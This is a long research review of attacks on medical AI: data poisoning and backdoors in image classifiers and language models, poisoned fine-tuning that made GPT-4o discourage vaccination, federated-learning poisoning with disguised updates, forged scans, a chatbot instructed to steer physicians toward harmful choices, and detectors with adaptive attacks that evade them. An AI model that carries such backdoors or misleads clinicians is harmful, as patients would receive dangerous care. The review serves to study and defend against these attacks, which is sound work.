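Poisoning a model is harder for attackers who cannot change labels. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two backdoor methods that keep the correct label and change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. With 500 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, the methods succeeded 1% and 2.7% of the time. With 250 poisoned images in a set of more varied photographs, neither succeeded in any of 25 trials. Both counts of poisoned images fall within the range that Abtahi and colleagues give.

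Backdoor attacks that keep the correct labels can work better when a larger share of the target class is poisoned. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), two such methods succeeded 48% and 2% of the time when a tenth of the target class was poisoned, so the researchers raised the share to half for their main tests. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) lists three influences on an attack's success: the fraction of data poisoned, the size of the trigger and the complexity of the model.

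So the claim holds only partly for image classifiers. Once an attack has enough poisoned images to work, adding clean ones may do little to stop it, but the number needed varies widely. None of these experiments kept the number of poisoned images constant while varying the size of a medical dataset, so it is plausible but untested that 250 poisoned X-rays in a million could corrupt a diagnostic model.

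There is even less evidence on medical foundation models. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical attacker who poisons a foundation model at its manufacturer with 1,000 to 2,000 samples, so that hospitals pass the backdoor on to their own classifiers. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested a general vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5, and found that image triggers that worked poorly when 1% of the data was poisoned became reliable at about 5%. But a backdoor may stop working when someone builds a new classifier on the model's features. Carlini and Terzis found that their backdoor sometimes worked in the original model but failed in a classifier built this way.

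### Is repeated exposure the explanation?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned images matters because training usually passes through the data several times. With 250 poisoned images, a model processes a poisoned image a total of 750 to 1,250 times in three to five passes. They consider this enough to embed a backdoor however much clean data there is.

The multiplication is right, but five passes also repeat every clean image five times, so the proportion of poisoned images stays the same. Souly and colleagues made only one pass in their fine-tuning experiments, and the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the data. Carlini and Terzis made thirty passes over 75 poisoned images, for 2,250 exposures. That is well above the supposedly sufficient 1,250, yet the backdoor weakened once the training set exceeded a million examples.

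The invented linear classifier from the earlier examples suggests a better explanation. Suppose it has an extra input, t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The weight of this input, v, starts at zero, and the other weights are already trained. The gradient of the loss with respect to v is

(p − y) · t.

On a clean image t is 0, so the gradient is 0 and v doesn't change, however many clean images the model trains on. When a healthy patient's X-ray carries the trigger and the false label "pneumothorax", t and y are both 1. The model gives pneumothorax a probability of 0.18, so the gradient is 0.18 − 1 = −0.82 and training increases v. With batches of sixteen and a learning rate (the factor that scales each step) of 0.1, the first such image adds 0.1 × 0.82 / 16, or about 0.005, to v.

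The steps shrink as the probability rises. After about 360 exposures, v reaches 1.5, which raises the patient's score from −1.5 to 0 and the probability to 50%. With 250 poisoned images, this happens during the second pass through the data, so repeated passes reduce the number of poisoned images the attacker needs. The number of clean images makes no difference because nothing in them contradicts the trigger.

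In a real network, the weights that respond to the trigger also respond to other things, so training on clean images can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their backdoor. This effect could also explain why 75 poisoned images were too few in the largest sets that Carlini and Terzis used. The learning rate also matters in practice. When Souly and colleagues reduced it to a sixteenth of its original value in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

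### Finding 250 images in a million

A larger collection does make poisoned images harder to find. The same 250 images are 2.5% of a collection of 10,000 but only 0.025% of a million. If an auditor draws m images at random from a collection of N, of which k are poisoned, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned image is approximately

1 − (1 − k/N)ᵐ.

| Collection | Images checked | Chance of drawing at least one poisoned image |
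|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 92% |

The auditor of the larger collection has to check a hundred times as many images for the same chance of success. Checking 10,000 images at one minute each takes about 167 hours. That is expensive but possible for a company preparing a medical product, so Abtahi and colleagues go too far in calling such a small share statistically invisible.

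An auditor who draws a poisoned image must also recognise it. If they recognise one in ten, the chance of catching any in a sample of 10,000 falls from 92% to 22%. A wrong label may not arouse suspicion in a collection like CheXNet's, where the labelling software made mistakes of its own. A black square of nine pixels near the edge of an X-ray could pass for a detector fault. The auditor might then correct that image's label and leave the other 249 poisoned images in place.

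### Language models that give medical advice

Language models learn from text that almost anyone can publish or edit. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, a common source of training data. In their own experiments, the poisoned models produced gibberish or unwanted German, which doctors would not mistake for medical advice. The backdoors they planted during initial training did not survive the later stage that teaches a model how to respond, although they note that other researchers found backdoors that did survive it in larger models.

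In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) had a model write harmful answers to patient notes from a public hospital database, then fine-tuned several language models on these answers. The attacks aimed to make the models discourage vaccination, recommend dangerous drug combinations or order unnecessary tests. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o gave each kind of advice after fine-tuning on clean or poisoned answers.

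| Advice | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

Scores on three standard sets of medical questions changed much less. On MedQA, the model trained to discourage vaccination scored 78.9%, compared with 81.9% after clean fine-tuning. The model trained to recommend dangerous drugs scored 80.2%, compared with 80.8%. Yang and colleagues conclude that performance was the same or only slightly worse, which is fair for most of the nine comparisons. On PubMedQA, however, the drug model fell from 67.7% to 61.2%, a drop too large to be explained by chance.

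These models are easier to detect than a backdoored classifier because they give the harmful advice on ordinary patient notes. Someone who asked GPT-4o about vaccination for a few dozen patients would have noticed the problem. The benchmarks didn't reveal it because they test general medical knowledge, so a hospital would also need to test the specific advice it plans to rely on.

The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. For the benchmark comparison, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on poisoned answers alone. When they varied the share of poisoned answers, harmful advice became more common as the share rose, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only at around 75%. A company that fine-tunes a model on such data has lost control of most or all of its training set, which is a very different situation from 250 bad documents on the web. Because the experiment varied the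 share, it does not show whether the number of poisoned answers would matter more.

### When hospitals train a model together

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without sharing patient records. A central server sends each hospital the current weights. The hospital trains the model on its own patients for a while and returns only the changes to the weights. The server averages these changes, applies them and starts another round. With n hospitals of equal size, one round is

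θ_new = θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n,

where Δ₁ is the change from the first hospital, and so on.

Keeping images at each hospital protects privacy but also makes poisoning harder to investigate. Abtahi and colleagues describe a project in which 50 hospitals contribute 20,000 examples each and one of them inserts 250 poisoned examples, which make up 1.25% of its data and 0.025% of the total. The server never receives the images, so nobody outside that hospital can audit them, and every participant gets the resulting model.

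A hospital that poisons only its images may achieve less in federated learning than in ordinary training, because the server divides its changes to the model by 50. In the linear example, one pass over 250 poisoned images raises the trigger's weight, v, from 0 to about 1.1. After averaging with 49 honest hospitals, whose images don't change v, the shared model's v is 0.02. At that rate, v would take nearly ninety rounds to reach 1.5, compared with two passes when all the data are in one place.

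But a dishonest hospital can edit its changes before sending them. Reporting a change of 75 in v would raise the shared model's v by 1.5 in a single round. The server might notice such an extreme value, so a careful attacker would spread the change over many rounds and keep each reported change within the normal range. Abtahi and colleagues warn that such changes can get past averaging methods designed to limit any one participant's influence.

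They also report that attacks using 250 poisoned samples from one participant succeeded at least 60% of the time in federated fine-tuning of language models. For this figure they cite a paper by Alexander Wan and colleagues on poisoning language models through examples of instructions and answers, which, judging by its title, is not about federated learning. The figure may come from one of the further sources listed in the article's supplement. In their own federated scenario, one hospital makes a shared pathology model miss rare cancers, and they estimate that this would take more than a year to discover. They base that estimate on expert judgement, not on an experiment in a hospital network.

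## Who would do this, and has it happened?

A hospital that runs a classifier on its own patients' images has nothing to gain by misleading it. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, suggests asking whether the people who send data to an algorithm want something different from the people who run it. Often they don't, but their interests conflict most clearly over payment, where a doctor supplies the evidence and an insurer's software helps decide whether it is good enough to justify paying.

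### A clinic that wants to be paid

In the example of the insurer that pays for a mole's removal only if a classifier calls the photograph malignant, Finlayson and colleagues expected a dishonest clinic to start by sending a photograph of another patient's melanoma. This takes no technical skill and works against any classifier, however robust. The clinic would need adversarial noise only once the insurer began to check, with audits or software, that each photograph showed the right patient.

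Finlayson's FAQ argues that many doctors would hesitate to send another patient's image, for legal and moral reasons, but would feel comfortable rotating a genuine photograph or choosing the most suspicious of several. Choosing doesn't require altering an image. If each of ten photographs of a benign mole had an independent 10% chance of a malignant score, the chance of getting at least one such score would be about 65%. Photographs of the same mole resemble each other, so the real gain would be smaller.

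In the FAQ, Finlayson called attacks on image classifiers hypothetical, having found no insurer or regulator that used such software to approve anything. That changed within a year, at least in dentistry. In January 2020, the dental software company Pearl launched two products for insurers (Pearl, 2020). One compares each X-ray with those from earlier claims to find duplicates. The other sorts claims into strong, moderate and weak, so the insurer can approve the strongest automatically. By 2022, according to MIT News, the insurers Guardian and Delta Dental were using similar software from another company, Overjet. Overjet's *AI: The New Standard for Utilization Review* advertises faster coverage decisions for over 100 million people.

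Pearl's trials with insurers also found an example of the first step Finlayson predicted. One dentist had used a single X-ray of a toothless mouth to get dentures approved for almost 40 patients. Pearl's estimate of $3–6 billion in previously uncounted dental fraud deserves caution because the company had a product to sell, but the reused X-ray is a specific finding.

A dentist who could move a weak claim into the strongest group might now get paid without anyone looking at the X-ray. Overjet sells software to dental practices as well as to insurers. If the two products share a neural network, a practice could see how an altered X-ray scores before submitting it. Nobody appears to have tested this.

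Some dentists have used a cruder method, altering teeth before X-raying them, that works on people as well as software. The US Department of Justice's *Grafton Dentist Sentenced to 54 months' imprisonment* (2022) describes a Wisconsin dentist who sold patients crowns they did not need, broke their teeth with a drill and sent insurers X-rays of the damage. He billed more than $4.2 million for crowns between 2016 and 2019. The department's *Sacramento Dentist Sentenced to over 3 Years in Prison* (2016) describes another dentist who drilled into teeth, put in temporary fillings and passed off X-rays of the fillings as evidence of decay.

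In both cases the X-rays were genuine and showed the right patient, so neither a search for duplicates nor a test for altered pixels would have flagged them. A classifier that found a broken tooth in the Wisconsin X-rays would have been correct.

### Choosing the right codes

Most insurance claims depend on codes for diagnoses and treatments rather than on images. Upcoding means billing for a more expensive service than the doctor provided. Finlayson and colleagues call it rampant, and they also describe subtler practices. The Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the combination, and to bill instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is accurate, but the doctor has left out metabolic syndrome to avoid a refusal.

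Word choice can serve the same purpose. In one invented example, a doctor lowers a patient's opioid-risk score by writing "lumbago" instead of "back pain" and "alcohol dependence" instead of "alcohol abuse". The first change is harmless, but the second is less so because doctors have long used "abuse" and "dependence" for different conditions.

In the FAQ, Finlayson defends calling such behaviour adversarial. Many researchers now define an adversarial example by its purpose, so data can count if someone shaped it to influence an algorithm. Billing staff who try different codes until a claim goes through are carrying out a slow black-box attack by hand. Finlayson concedes that this is technically boring, and that the billing examples were mainly meant to show that people already have reasons to manipulate medical data.

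Fewer of these practices meet the narrower definition, in which the medical content stays the same but the model's answer becomes wrong. Billing for a service that nobody performed falsifies the facts, so it is closer to a forged scan. Leaving out the code for metabolic syndrome fits better, but only if the insurer should have refused the claim.

### Software that looks for diagnoses

Finlayson and colleagues also predicted that software would search for the most profitable combinations of codes. Many US hospitals now use AI that writes notes from doctors' conversations with patients, and some use programs that scan the record for further diagnoses to bill. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effects of these tools in claims to Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers between April 2022 and March 2025. These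 insurers pay hospitals more for an admission if the patient has certain additional diagnoses.

Wennberg and colleagues compared how often hospitals coded anaemia after heavy bleeding in maternity patients with how often they gave blood transfusions, a common treatment for it.

| Hospitals | Anaemia coded, 2022 | Anaemia coded, 2025 | Transfusion, 2022 | Transfusion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia codes rose by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
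| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the first group, the diagnosis became three times as common, while transfusions rose by only half. But these hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, so some of the increase may have corrected earlier under-recording. The software companies make this argument in their defence, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. Under-recording could explain a rise to around 8%, but not so easily a rise to 12.3%. One insurer also audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the diagnosis had become much more common, and fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. This is strong evidence of overcoding at that hospital system, though the insurer also had to pay for the cases it audited.

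The link to AI is weaker. According to Digital Health Insights, the research does not establish which AI tools the hospitals used, if any. Wennberg and colleagues also make no finding about intent. The insurers' association, BCBSA, nevertheless estimates that about $2.3 billion of spending nationwide may be tied to more aggressive coding with AI. In later research, reported by LaPointe, BCBSA puts the cost to the association at about $942 million over two years.

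In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association (AHA) rejects the accusation. It argues that hospitals are treating sicker patients, partly because simpler care has moved elsewhere, and reports that a standard measure of how ill hospital patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. An ageing population could explain a gradual national rise, but it does not explain well why one diagnosis tripled among new mothers at some hospitals and barely rose at others.

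Even if AI did cause the increase, it may not have misled any classifier, because the extra diagnoses may have met the payment rules. The dispute shows that hospitals have a strong incentive to shape their data and can buy software that helps, but it is not evidence of adversarial examples in the technical sense.

### Attack or workaround?

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects to treating doctors as the likely attackers. An adversarial example changes an input to make a correct answer wrong, whereas a workaround changes it to make a wrong answer correct. Slee compares doctors with welfare case workers in Ontario, who lost the power to decide claims when the province introduced a scoring system. The case workers learned to enter clients' details in ways that produced the decisions they thought the law required.

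An attack and a workaround are opposites in a laboratory, where researchers know the right answer for every image, but they can look identical in a clinic, where the right answer may be unknown. Slee concludes that calling every such change an attack means siding with the insurer, or with the company that sold it the software. Slee also objects to the proposal to store a digital fingerprint of each image when it is taken, because a rule against altering data would also stop doctors from correcting the software's mistakes.

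Slee is right about the word but slightly unfair to Finlayson and colleagues. They wrote that many attacks could come from a wish to provide good care, and imagined a doctor adding special codes or phrases to a record so that a patient in desperate need can get an opioid, which is effectively a workaround. They also acknowledged that nobody can always tell from a photograph whether a mole is cancerous. Unlike Slee, they concluded from this that a dishonest clinic could alter borderline cases with little fear of being found out.

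Whether anyone can tell an honest correction from a fraud depends on what becomes known later. A surgeon who removes a mole can send it to a pathologist. If a clinic alters photographs only to correct the classifier's mistakes, a good share of those moles should turn out to be malignant, whereas most should be benign if it does so for money. One borderline mole would prove little, but several hundred would be strong evidence. The anaemia audit worked in a similar way, by comparing the bill with the patient's chart. Pain is harder to check because no later test can show whether a patient needed the opioid, so outsiders may never be able to tell the difference.

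### An insurer that wants to pay less

An insurer has little need for adversarial examples because it controls the classifier. If it approves claims that score above 0.5, it can raise the threshold to 0.7 and refuse more claims without altering any images. A doctor who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the threshold has changed.

The AHA accuses insurers of something similar with billing codes. It says that their software automatically reduces payments for more complex care without anyone reading the medical record, and that insurers often reverse these reductions on appeal. The AHA represents the hospitals that lose this money, so its account deserves as much caution as the insurers' research. The method it describes is much simpler than an attack on a model.

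Insurers can also have a reason to make patients look sicker. In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers to cover older people and pays more for those with more serious diagnoses. In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which both insures and treats patients, agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations about invalid diagnosis codes. Bloomberg Law's *Kaiser Affiliates Agree to $556 Million False Claims Settlement* (2026) says the central allegation was that, between 2009 and 2018, Kaiser pressed doctors to alter records after patients' visits. Kaiser did not admit liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kaiser Settles Medicare Fraud Allegations for $556 Million* (2026).

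The Department of Justice's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes a settlement similar to Kaiser's with another large insurer, and Sidley's *DOJ Continues Medicare Advantage Enforcement Focus with $541.5 Million Settlement* (2026) describes one with a group of medical providers in Florida. The same insurer can therefore profit when a patient looks healthier on a hospital's bill and when a patient looks sicker in the government's calculation of its payment. In all three cases, the defendants allegedly submitted false codes, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

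### A company testing a drug

Finlayson and colleagues also imagined a drug trial in which an algorithm measures the result. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration was interested in using such measurements to judge new treatments. A company could add noise to images taken after treatment so that the algorithm measured an improvement. The motive might be profit, or a belief that a drug with borderline results would save lives.

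The company would have excellent access, since it collects the images and would probably know in advance which algorithm will measure them. But in a blinded trial, the people handling the images don't know who received the drug. If they added the same noise to everyone's images, the results would improve in both the treated and untreated groups, and the difference between them would stay much the same. The attacker would first have to find out who received what, and anyone who knew that could bias the trial more simply, such as by finding reasons to exclude treated patients who did badly. A trial that only compares patients before and after treatment lacks this protection.

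### Insiders and outside criminals

An unhappy employee might have access to a hospital's image archive or a model's training data. Abtahi and colleagues describe an insider poisoning an X-ray archive, but their example is hypothetical. Poisoning would be an odd form of revenge because the damage appears only after someone has trained and installed the model, and the attacker may have left by then. Deleting files or changing a patient's report would do harm at once. An employee who knows of a fraud can also report it, sometimes for a large reward. Two former Kaiser employees who did so will receive $95 million of the settlement.

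An outsider must first get into a hospital's systems, which is sometimes easy. Hospitals store and send scans with a standard called DICOM, and anyone on the internet can reach some DICOM servers. HIPAA Journal reports that the security company TrendAI found 3,627 of these servers in more than 100 countries, a third of them in the United States. Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* adds that 99.56% accepted connections without checking the name given by the connecting computer. That check is weak anyway, because an outsider who learns an accepted name can use it.

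Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) reports a smaller search that found more than 30 such systems in the United Kingdom. Rapid7 confirmed only that the systems responded and did not try to open any records. Such counts can include decoys that security researchers set up to attract intruders. A server that accepts a connection also won't necessarily let a stranger replace an image, so the figures don't establish that thousands of archives could be altered.

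An intruder who gets into a hospital's systems can steal the records, or lock them and demand a ransom. Changing a diagnosis is harder to profit from, because the criminal needs a particular victim and someone who will pay for the result. If a doctor will also read the scan, noise that misleads only the software may not be enough, and the intruder would do better to forge visible signs of disease. Researchers did this with CT scans in a security test at a hospital.

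Finlayson's FAQ calls it unlikely that people would use adversarial attacks to injure patients, and compares them with attacks on pacemakers. For more than a decade, researchers had known how to hack pacemakers, but few people seemed to want to. The comparison is reasonable for violence but not for fraud, where the attacker expects to be paid, may not need to hurt anyone and can repeat the attack with every patient.

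### How much does the lack of reports prove?

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. The frauds described above were not such attacks, since they involved damaged teeth, a reused X-ray and, allegedly, false diagnosis codes. Oda and Takemoto misled skin-cancer apps in public use by putting transparent stickers on phone cameras, but they did it as a security test.

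If each attack has a chance d of being discovered and made public, the chance that n separate attacks all stay hidden is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

Suppose d, the chance that an attack leaves a public trace, is 1%. Fifty attacks would then have a 61% chance of leaving none, so a lack of reports would be very weak evidence that they hadn't happened. With 300 attacks, the chance falls to 5%, and a lack of reports becomes fairly good evidence against them. But if d is only 0.1%, 300 attacks would still have a 74% chance of leaving no trace.

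Nobody has measured d, but it is probably small, because someone would have to suspect the image, find an unaltered copy, compare the two and publish the result. A classifier's wrong answer arouses little suspicion by itself, since it can look like an ordinary error. The Thai chest X-ray system, for example, missed plenty of disease at new hospitals with no attacker involved.

Even crude fraud can escape notice. The dentist with the toothless X-ray got approval for patient after patient. Pearl's chief executive, Ophir Tanz, told Dentistry33 that a claims examiner cannot recognise a reused X-ray without remembering the earlier one. An adversarial X-ray would be even harder to spot, because it could show the right patient and would not have to match any earlier claim.

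Large-scale fraud is easier to detect than one altered scan a year because it leaves a pattern outside the images. The evidence at the Wisconsin dentist's trial included the number of crowns he fitted each year, which put him in or above the 95th percentile for the state. A clinic that used adversarial noise to justify hundreds of needless operations would have equally unusual bills, and investigators could find the fraud without discovering how the clinic had altered the images.

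## Would a doctor or a detection program notice?

A doctor might notice that an image looks wrong, or that the software's answer doesn't fit what the image shows. A faint perturbation is hard to see, but it leaves the disease visible, so a radiologist who reads the X-ray independently can still make the right diagnosis. They will probably assume the software made an ordinary error. A forged scan is harder to guard against because it can lead the radiologist and the software to the same false diagnosis, and their agreement makes that diagnosis look more certain.

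### Forged CT scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) added lung tumours to CT scans of people without cancer and removed them from scans of people with it. Their program cut a small cube out of the scan, blanked its centre and used a neural network to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. To add a tumour, it used a network trained on large nodules (round growths that may be cancerous). To remove one, it used a network trained on tiny harmless nodules, which filled the gap with healthy-looking lung. Both were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images, another is trained to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Despite the name, a GAN's output is not usually an adversarial example.

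Three radiologists with two to seven years' experience diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that 60 of them were forged. They found cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had tumours added, and agreed that about a third of these cases needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. The article gives two figures for how often they missed a cancer that had been removed from a scan, 94% and 96%, but its patient-by-patient counts give 90%. On the 20 genuine scans, the radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings. Only one of them mentioned noticing some odd noise, near a single removed tumour.

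The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans, ten of them forged. The warning helped with added tumours but hardly at all with removed ones. The article gives inconsistent figures, reporting in different places that additions still misled the radiologists 60% or 70% of the time, and removals 87% or 90%. All these figures are rough because there were only five forged scans of each kind. The difference makes sense, though, because a suspicious radiologist can inspect an added nodule, while a removed one leaves only normal-looking lung.

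Cruder forgeries are much easier to spot. When Mirsky and colleagues had a program paste real tumours into other people's scans, one of the radiologists recognised all ten fakes, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

Software would have been little help as a second opinion. The researchers ran the blind-trial scans through a lung cancer model that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017. It reported cancer in all 30 patients with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 whose tumours had been removed. Mirsky and colleagues describe the software as completely fooled, which slightly overstates the result for removals. Because the scans were forgeries, the result is weak evidence of how well the model resists adversarial examples.

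With a hospital's permission, the team also tested whether an intruder could reach the scans. They intercepted unencrypted images of a medical dummy on the hospital's internal network before a radiologist would have seen them.

### Can radiologists learn to spot forgeries?

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, gave specialists the easier task of looking only for forgeries. They trained GANs to add cancerous tissue to mammograms or remove it, and first tested the results on a breast cancer classifier with an AUC of 0.82. The forgeries changed the classifier's answer for 251 (69.1%) of the 363 images it had originally classified correctly. Removing a cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases, and adding one worked in 209 of 319.

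Five breast radiologists then sorted 436 mammograms, half of them forged, into real, fake and unsure, without making any diagnoses. Afterwards they studied 100 genuine images, each beside its forged version and a third image showing the difference, and repeated the test on new images.

| Radiologist (years of experience) | Forgeries found, before and after training | Genuine images recognised, before and after training |
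|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training helped the four more experienced radiologists with little or no downside. The table supports this only for radiologist 3. Radiologist 2 found more forgeries but also rejected half of the genuine images, so this radiologist seems to have become more suspicious rather than better at judging images. The least experienced radiologist got worse. The training was a short session without a teacher, so better training might help more.

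The radiologists also mistook genuine images for fakes. In an earlier round, they reviewed 100 images without being told that all were genuine, and three of the five radiologists called at least 40% of the images fake.

### X-rays from general-purpose image generators

In 2019, making a convincing forgery required training a specialised network, but now anyone can ask a commercial image generator for an X-ray. In a study led by Mickael Tordjman, 17 radiologists diagnosed 154 X-rays, half of them generated by ChatGPT, without knowing the study's purpose. When asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, only seven mentioned artificial images, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. Once the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic, they told real from fake 75% of the time on average. Individual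 scores ranged from 58% to 92% and were unrelated to years of experience, the Radiological Society of North America reports in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026).

Tordjman advises looking for images that are too perfect, with overly smooth bones, very straight spines and symmetrical lungs. These signs are flaws of one generation of software and may not last. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two newer generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview. Each generator produced diseased chest X-rays both from a written description alone and from a description plus a real, normal X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age. Four radiologists judged the results one at a time, mixed with genuine X-rays of the same diseases.

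They recognised 56% of the X-rays made from text alone but only 34% of those based on a real X-ray. They also called 7.6% of the genuine X-rays synthetic. A real X-ray supplies plausible ribs, noise and contrast, so the generator only has to add the disease. Someone making a false insurance claim could do the same with a normal X-ray of their own chest.

The radiologists did much better when Wang and colleagues showed them a synthetic X-ray they had missed next to a genuine one. They picked out the synthetic one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A doctor in a clinic rarely has a matching image to compare. An earlier X-ray of the same patient might serve a similar purpose, but the study did not test that.

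Other kinds of scan may be harder to judge. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a test in which 182 radiologists recognised 75% of synthetic images and 83% of genuine ones. They did worse on CT and MRI than on X-rays and ultrasound, but the test had only 30 images, so one or two convincing fakes could account for much of the gap. The most convincing fake, a CT scan of a head, was recognised by 24% of the radiologists.

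### When the software gives misleading advice

Doctors can also fail to notice that software has been set up to mislead them. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had 225 physicians from 42 countries make decisions about brain-injured and other critically ill neurological patients with a chatbot's help. Each physician used the same model twice, once when the researchers had instructed it to steer towards correct choices and once when they had instructed it to steer towards harmful ones. Harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, and correct ones fell from 83% to 25%. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the misleading chatbot, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians suspected deliberate steering. The study compared the misleading chatbot with a helpful one, not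 with doctors working alone, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice. It also tested supervision by doctors, not an attack on a classifier, and doctors may find a classifier's unexplained score easier to overrule than a chatbot's reasoned advice. Still, the results suggest that a doctor's final say may not be a sufficient safeguard.

### Looking inside the network

Software can check for changes that no person can see. A perturbation may be invisible in the X-ray, but it can only change the diagnosis by altering the features that the classifier's last layer uses. A detector is a second program that examines these features and estimates whether someone has tampered with the image.

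Ma and colleagues, whose attacks reduced medical classifiers to almost zero accuracy, also built four detectors. They recorded the features of genuine and adversarial images, then trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The most direct detector used the features from the second-last layer as they were. Another used a single number calculated from them, the kernel density:

d(x) = the average of exp(−‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / σ²) over training images x′ of the same class.

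As before, f(x) stands for an image's features, and σ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. A training image with identical features contributes 1 to the average, one at a distance of σ contributes 0.37, and one at 3σ contributes about 0.0001. If the model classifies an X-ray as healthy but the density is very low, hardly any healthy X-rays in the training data have similar features.

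Both detectors had AUCs above 0.98 against all four attacks on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. The other two were less reliable, and one had an AUC of only 0.65 against FGSM on skin images. Detectors trained only on FGSM images also detected the other attacks. On everyday photographs, the same kinds of detector often score below 0.80 against some attacks. Ma and colleagues think attacks on medical images are easier to detect because the model's features for these images are so simple that any distortion stands out. If so, the standard attacks on medical classifiers are easy to detect for reasons related to why the classifiers are easy to attack.

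The standard attacks do nothing to avoid detection. PGD, for example, raises the classifier's loss without limiting how unusual the features become. Detectors should therefore also be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2020) used an adaptive attack to lower the AUCs of five feature-based detectors from about 0.99 or higher to between 0 and 0.82. An AUC of 0 means that the detector rated every altered image as more normal than every genuine one.

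### Why reliable detection is so hard

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that recognising a tampered image is closely linked to diagnosing it correctly despite the tampering. Anyone with a detector that is reliable for all changes up to ε could, in principle, use it to build a classifier that withstands all changes up to ε/2.

The classifier receives an image that someone may have changed by up to ε/2. It searches the images within ε/2 of this one until it finds one that the detector accepts, then returns the original model's diagnosis for that image. The search must succeed because the unaltered image is within range and the detector accepts it. The image it finds is at most ε from the unaltered one. A reliable detector accepts such an image only if the model diagnoses it correctly, so the returned diagnosis is correct.

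Nobody could run this search in practice because there are far too many images to try, but the idea is useful for checking published results. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best researchers had built. It is more likely that the detectors were tested against weak attacks.

### A detector that adds noise

In October 2026, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, presented a detector for radiology that needs no second network. It adds faint random noise to an image and compares the model's output before and after. The idea is that an adversarial perturbation depends on precise changes to many pixels, which the noise disrupts, whereas a genuine image keeps roughly the same score. The program does this eight times, takes the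 median change and raises an alarm if it exceeds

θ = 2 · s,

where s is the standard deviation of the changes that noise causes in genuine images. Suppose s is 0.04, so the threshold is 0.08. An X-ray whose score for pneumonia moves from 0.90 to 0.86 passes, and one whose score drops to 0.70 raises an alarm.

They tested three types of network on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of the altered images and flagged 3.0% of the genuine ones. That is a good result for such a simple method. Their conclusion refers to "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", but they did not try to craft one. Earlier in the article, they argue only that it is difficult to create an attack that survives noise.

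Other researchers have created such attacks. Han's attack on heart tracings usually still worked after noise was added, and perturbations designed to be printed and photographed survive much greater distortion. If no attack within 1% of the brightness range could get past the new detector, Tramèr's argument implies that there is also a classifier that withstands any change of up to 0.5%. The accuracy of Ma's retinal and chest X-ray models had already fallen to zero at 0.4%. Such a classifier may be possible, but showing that it exists would take much stronger evidence than a test against standard attacks.

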